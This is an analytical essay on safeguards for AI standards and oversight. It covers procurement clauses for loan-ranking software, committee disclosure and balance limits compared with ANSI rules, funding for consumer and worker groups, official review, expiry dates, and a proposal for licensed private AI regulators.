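Suppose a bank wants to buy software that ranks loan applications. The supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and offers to follow the FINOS framework. The bank could accept the offer on these conditions:

1. The catalogue is a minimum. The contract should state that following it does not by itself satisfy the supplier's other duties. Otherwise the supplier may argue after a failure that the catalogue was all it had agreed to.
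2. Extra clauses cover the gaps that matter for this product. The bank can find them by matching the catalogue against a longer list, such as MIT's, and asking whom the software could harm. Discrimination matters a great deal for loan software and weapons do not, so a few clauses may be enough.
3. The supplier provides test results as well as documents. A written policy on bias shows that somebody considered the subject. A test result shows what the software did, provided the bank also learns which version the tester used, on what data, and who paid for the test.
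4. The contract names the catalogue's version and a review date. A later version applies only if both sides agree to it. FINOS published three versions in about sixteen months, so a yearly review is reasonable, with an earlier one after a serious incident or a change of the underlying model.

These steps follow from the known faults of catalogues. No research seems to exist on whether buyers who take these steps have fewer problems afterwards.

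### A sample clause

The supplier's certificate leaves a gap that the bank should close, because ISO defines risk by its effect on an organisation's own objectives. That definition is one reason the European Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". The expert also said that nobody on the international committee had challenged it until the Europeans had to fit it to a law.

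The bank could add a clause like this one:

> "Risk" in this agreement includes harm to the health, safety or fundamental rights of anyone whose application the software ranks, whether or not it would cost the supplier or the bank anything. The supplier will test each new version by the method in Schedule 2 before the bank puts it into use. The supplier will give the bank the approval and error rates for each group listed there, with enough detail for another tester to repeat the work. The bank may refuse a version that exceeds the limits in Schedule 2. If the bank refuses a version, the supplier will keep the last accepted version available for twelve months.

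The first sentence closes the gap in ISO's definition. The rest gives the bank something to check and a remedy if the result is bad.

Schedule 2 is the hard part because the bank has to decide how large a difference between groups it will accept. Some reasonable limits conflict with each other. If one group repays loans less often than another, the software cannot give both groups the same approval rate and the same error rates unless its predictions are no better than chance. Some laws restrict the collection of data on race or ethnicity, so the bank's lawyers would have to adapt the test to local rules.

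The clause protects applicants only if the bank enforces it. A rejected applicant usually cannot enforce a contract between two companies, and a bank under pressure to launch a product may accept a poor result. A small bank may not get the clause. It could then test the software itself on past applications, use the software only to sort documents, or ask its trade association to seek the clause for all its members.

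### Disclosing employers and clients

The easiest safeguard for a regulator is to require drafters to disclose whom they work for. If seven speakers share an employer, the chair can then avoid mistaking their agreement for a broad consensus, and the regulator can see who wanted a requirement removed.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that accredits American standards developers, already requires some disclosure. Under its rules (ANSI, 2025), interested parties can ask for the name, affiliation and interest category of every voting member, and for the sponsor of any member who takes part as an individual. The developer must answer each objection to a draft in writing, with reasons, and report unresolved objections to the members so that they can change their votes. A record like this would help anyone trying to prove or disprove capture, because it links a disputed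 passage to the people who objected to it and the reasons the developer gave.

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that any requirement for CEN and CENELEC to disclose who sits on their groups or what those groups write would first need an assessment of its effect on their business model. That is a fair concern about drafts, because the two bodies' members sell the finished standards, but a list of participants' employers seems less likely to reduce sales. ANSI's rules suggest that standards bodies can work with this much disclosure, although they don't prove that disclosure improves the standards.

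Disclosure fails when people can describe themselves as they like. Adler (2019), in *Comments on Proposed revisions to the ANSI Essential Requirements*, complained of "many instances" in which people with financial ties to an industry took part as "General Interest" members. Adler, then a commissioner at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, was writing only for himself. He wanted full disclosure of direct and indirect financial connections from people working on health and safety standards, and noted that many standards developers already used detailed forms.

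ANSI's current definition of a sponsor covers only organisations that pay specifically for someone's part in the standards work. A consultant who earns most of her income from one AI vendor, but pays for her own travel to the meetings, might have no sponsor to name. A regulator should therefore ask participants to name recent clients that the standard would affect, as well as whoever paid for their travel.

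### Limiting one interest's share of the votes

ANSI also has rules on balance. In committees that write safety-related standards, no single interest category should make up more than one-third of the members, and in other committees no category should have a majority. ANSI calls these the "historical" criteria and can approve a different formula. A committee that fails them has to look for more members from other groups but can keep working.

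ANSI has no authority over JTC 21, the European committee writing standards for the AI Act, but its one-third safety limit gives an idea of how far JTC 21 may be from balance. Applied to Corporate Europe Observatory's count of 143 people, the limit would allow at most 47 in any interest category.

| Treatment of the 24 consultants | Industry total | Share of 143 | One-third limit | Majority limit |
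| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as industry | 78 | 55% | Exceeded by 31 people | Exceeded |
| Not counted as industry | 54 | 38% | Exceeded by 7 people | Met |

Industry's share of JTC 21 exceeds the safety limit whether or not consultants count as industry. To meet the limit without removing anyone, JTC 21 would need 91 more people from outside industry if consultants count as industry, or 19 more if they do not. Industry exceeds the looser majority limit only if consultants are counted as industry.

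However, the sample is incomplete. If JTC 21 had 200 experts and everyone missing from the sample came from outside industry, the corporate share would fall to 27%, within the one-third limit, but industry's share would still exceed the limit if consultants were included. So the conclusion that industry exceeds the limit is fairly strong if consultants count as industry and weak otherwise.

ANSI's rules generally classify consultants by the interests of their employers or of the sponsors they represent, so ANSI would probably not accept either way of counting the 24 consultants. Some might count as industry and others might not. The rules also call for standards developers to consider separate categories for producers and users. Many of the 54 corporate experts work for companies that may mainly buy AI or build it into other products, such as medical devices. At least 15 people in the sample,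 or about 10%, were current employees of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google or Huawei, so a category made up only of large AI developers might well stay within the limit.

The calculation also applies ANSI's limit to JTC 21's experts, who draft the standards, although the limit is meant for those who vote. In Europe, the national standards bodies vote, so a regulator would learn more by applying the limit to the national committees that decide those votes. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 30 industry members among the Dutch committee's 52, when a one-third limit would allow 17. This shows an imbalance between industry and everyone else, but not who won any argument, because the industry members could still include AI buyers and vendors with opposing interests.

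Developers can also weaken a limit by dividing an industry into smaller categories. If large AI vendors, small AI vendors and cloud companies each had 20% of the seats, each category would be within the limit, although together they would have 60%. ANSI forbids categories created to avoid the balance rules, but it tests for dominance only when an interested party complains in writing. Adler proposed limiting the categories for consumer safety standards to producer, user and general interest, but ANSI's 2025 rules still allow others.

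Adler's 2018 proposal, which he attached to his comments, went further. It would have put trade association staff, paid consultants and industry retirees in the business group and given each of the three groups exactly one-third of the votes. It would also have barred anyone who had ever earned money from the product from joining the other two groups. This would stop lobbyists from posing as neutral experts, but in AI it could also exclude a university researcher who once worked for a developer and knows how its models are made.

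Even a limit that works as intended is better at stopping a bad requirement than at getting a good one adopted. ANSI suggests, for example, that a text should need approval from at least two-thirds of those voting, not counting abstentions. Suppose a committee has 30 members, ten of them AI vendors, and the vendors all oppose an expensive safety test. The test passes if the other 20 members, exactly two-thirds, vote for it. If one of them abstains, only 19 of 29 votes are in favour and the test fails.

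Missing requirements are the more likely danger in AI catalogues, so a one-third limit on vendors still leaves them much of the power to keep requirements out. A regulator could ask the committee to publish any requirement that won a majority but fell short of two-thirds, along with the reasons for opposing it. The regulator could then decide for itself whether to adopt the requirement.

### Paying for other groups to take part

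A seat on a committee is of little use to a group that cannot afford to send anyone. The EU therefore pays four organisations to represent interests that standards bodies tend to neglect. The European Commission gave the Ombudsman these yearly averages:

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | Average grant per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million |
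| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 |

The total is about €4.2 million, and it has to cover all European standards work, including toys and machinery as well as AI. Almost two-fifths goes to an organisation that represents businesses, some of which sell AI.

Some evidence suggests that the grants increase participation. Funding for the four organisations grew between 2015 and 2023, and a Commission evaluation published in June 2025 found that they were taking part in more technical discussions. This does not show that they changed more standards. They still have no vote in CEN and CENELEC, and no automatic right to attend the international committees where many texts begin. Camille Dornier, formerly of BEUC, said that attending those committees would require them to double their resources.

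The same evaluation found that EU money mostly offsets the four organisations' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Both can be right, because an organisation can have enough money for the few meetings it attends but not for the rest.

There seems to be no public figure for the cost of full participation in JTC 21, but it can be roughly estimated. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation said that gathering her members' views while taking part in meetings is a full-time job. JTC 21 has five working groups. Assuming an expert costs €100,000 a year in pay, travel and overheads, one for each group would cost €500,000 a year. That is more than the Confederation's average grant for all the European standards it follows. A regulator that wants groups like the Confederation to take part should ask them for a real budget, including the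 cost of writing alternative text and attending the international meetings.

### Review before endorsement

Review by officials has the best evidence behind it, because there is a documented case in which it changed the outcome, the European Commission's refusal of ISO/IEC 42001. Review also works better when it starts early. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and the Commission says their presence helps it find problems before a draft is finished. When it relied on outside consultants for these checks, it commonly had to reject finished standards or send them back for more work.

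Early involvement can make officials less independent, though. Five of the seven observers come from a unit that will also supply expertise for the final assessment. After two years of advising a working group, officials may find it hard to tell the group that its standard is inadequate, and may come to see the subject as its members do. People who did not attend the meetings should take part in the final decision.

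Reviewers also need a substantive benchmark. If the law doesn't specify how much bias is acceptable, a reviewer has little basis for rejecting a lenient limit. The legislature or the regulator has to decide how much is acceptable before the review begins.

### Expiry dates and a public alternative

An endorsement with an expiry date lapses unless officials renew it. The people who want to keep the text therefore have to make the case for it, whereas critics of a permanent endorsement have to persuade the government to act. Under ANSI's rules, a developer that wants to keep a standard unchanged still has to invite public comment. Without a firm date, a temporary text can last for many years, as did some of the auditing standards that the PCAOB took over from the profession.

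The known weakness of expiry dates is that an overworked agency can extend them routinely because nothing has obviously gone wrong. They can also harm companies if a text lapses before anyone has written a replacement. For AI, two or three years would probably be short enough to catch most important changes and long enough for companies to recover the cost of compliance, but this is a judgement, since nobody has compared different periods.

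A public alternative is a text that officials prepare themselves and can use if the private one is late or weak. The common specifications allowed by the AI Act are an example. Companies feel pressure from it to compromise only if they believe officials can and will finish it. Officials can also give way, as the SEC's chairman did over stock options.

### Licensed private regulators

The main safeguard in Ball's proposal for private oversight of AI developers is the threat of losing a licence. He took much of the idea from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their version, a government licenses several private regulators in each field, and companies must choose one but can switch. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which, as Ball points out, would be subject to such a system.

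Ball's version is voluntary for developers and would work like this:

1. A legislature creates a commission. Some of its members hold relevant public posts, such as director of NIST, and elected officials appoint the rest.
2. The commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and can demonstrate that they are independent of industry.
3. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards, certifies the developers that meet them, and audits those developers once a year.
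4. A certified developer is protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The commission audits the private bodies and decides periodically whether to renew their licences. It can revoke a licence if a body was negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

To protect the bodies' independence, Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who recently worked in it. He prefers limiting these hires to banning them because some of the experts the bodies need will have to come from AI companies.

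One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Ball answers that when a regulator loses its licence, all its clients lose their legal protection. If two developers use the same lax regulator and one causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the regulator's licence, which exposes the other developer to lawsuits as well. Careful developers should therefore avoid a regulator with a reputation for leniency.

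This is a better answer than most systems of private auditing have. The White House accord, for example, has no licences for auditors and no penalty for choosing a weak one. But Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" that the commission would use only for serious misconduct, so a slightly too lenient regulator could probably keep its licence. The threat also becomes less believable as a regulator gains clients. If one body certified most of the leading developers, revoking its licence would remove protection from all of them, including those that had done nothing wrong. Officials had a similar problem after Arthur Andersen collapsed. Only four large audit firms remained, and closing another would have left big companies with very few to choose from.

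The penalty also depends on someone noticing the harm. It could work for a cyberattack that causes large losses, but gradual harms would rarely lead to a revocation. Ball limits his proposal to physical injury and loss of property. Legislators could add discrimination, but he says they would then have to protect developers from claims under civil rights law. A job applicant could then lose a legal claim in exchange for oversight that nobody has yet shown to work.

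Ball defends the exchange partly by pointing to the cost of lawsuits. He cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% under the government's compensation programme for vaccine injuries. That is a good argument for a compensation programme, but his proposal doesn't include one. Someone harmed by a fraudster who used a certified model could still sue the fraudster, who may have no money.

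Ball also describes weaker forms of protection. The law could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care but let a victim prove otherwise, or it could end full protection above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. A legislature that wants to try the idea should start with the presumption, because a mistake by a private regulator would then make a victim's case harder to win but wouldn't end it. Ball accepts that some developers might not join on those terms.

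### When safeguards leave no standard

Every safeguard takes time or excludes somebody, so a regulator that demands all of them may get no standard. The Commission made this point about conflicts of interest, since a strict ban would exclude every company that sells AI. A strict one-third limit on industry experts could have a similar effect. JTC 21, which is already late, would have to add up to 91 outside experts or remove up to 46 industry experts. The second figure is higher than the excess of 31 because each removal also shrinks the committee.

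Delay also harms people, such as the EU job applicants who are still waiting for the AI Act's protection. Simcoe's findings on academic and non-profit authors suggest that adding public-interest groups may slow the work, even when it improves the result. Companies that benefit from delay might support a demanding procedure because it is slow.

The number of safeguards should depend on what the regulator wants to do with the text:

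| Planned use of the catalogue | Conditions to set first | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mention it as one useful source | Drafters disclose employers and clients; the regulator names the version | Companies can still ignore a weak text |
| Presume that companies following it obey the law | Add independent review, an expiry date and paid participants from affected groups | Authorities would have to prove that a compliant company fell short |
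| Protect companies from victims' claims | Add proof that the controls reduce the harm in question, and another way to compensate victims | People could lose compensation because of a drafting error |

The table omits balance limits because they work better as a warning than as a condition. When one interest holds more than a third of the votes, the regulator can review the text more strictly and pay for more outside experts while drafting continues. ANSI's rule is similar, since an unbalanced committee has to recruit but can keep working.

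The regulator should also decide at the start what will happen if the committee misses its deadline. If the law can't take effect until the standard is finished, anyone who dislikes the law has a reason to keep arguing. If the law takes effect on time and companies can follow a short interim text written by officials, opponents gain much less from delay. The interim text could be crude, for example requiring lenders to measure and report approval and error rates by group, and the regulator could replace it when a better private standard arrives.
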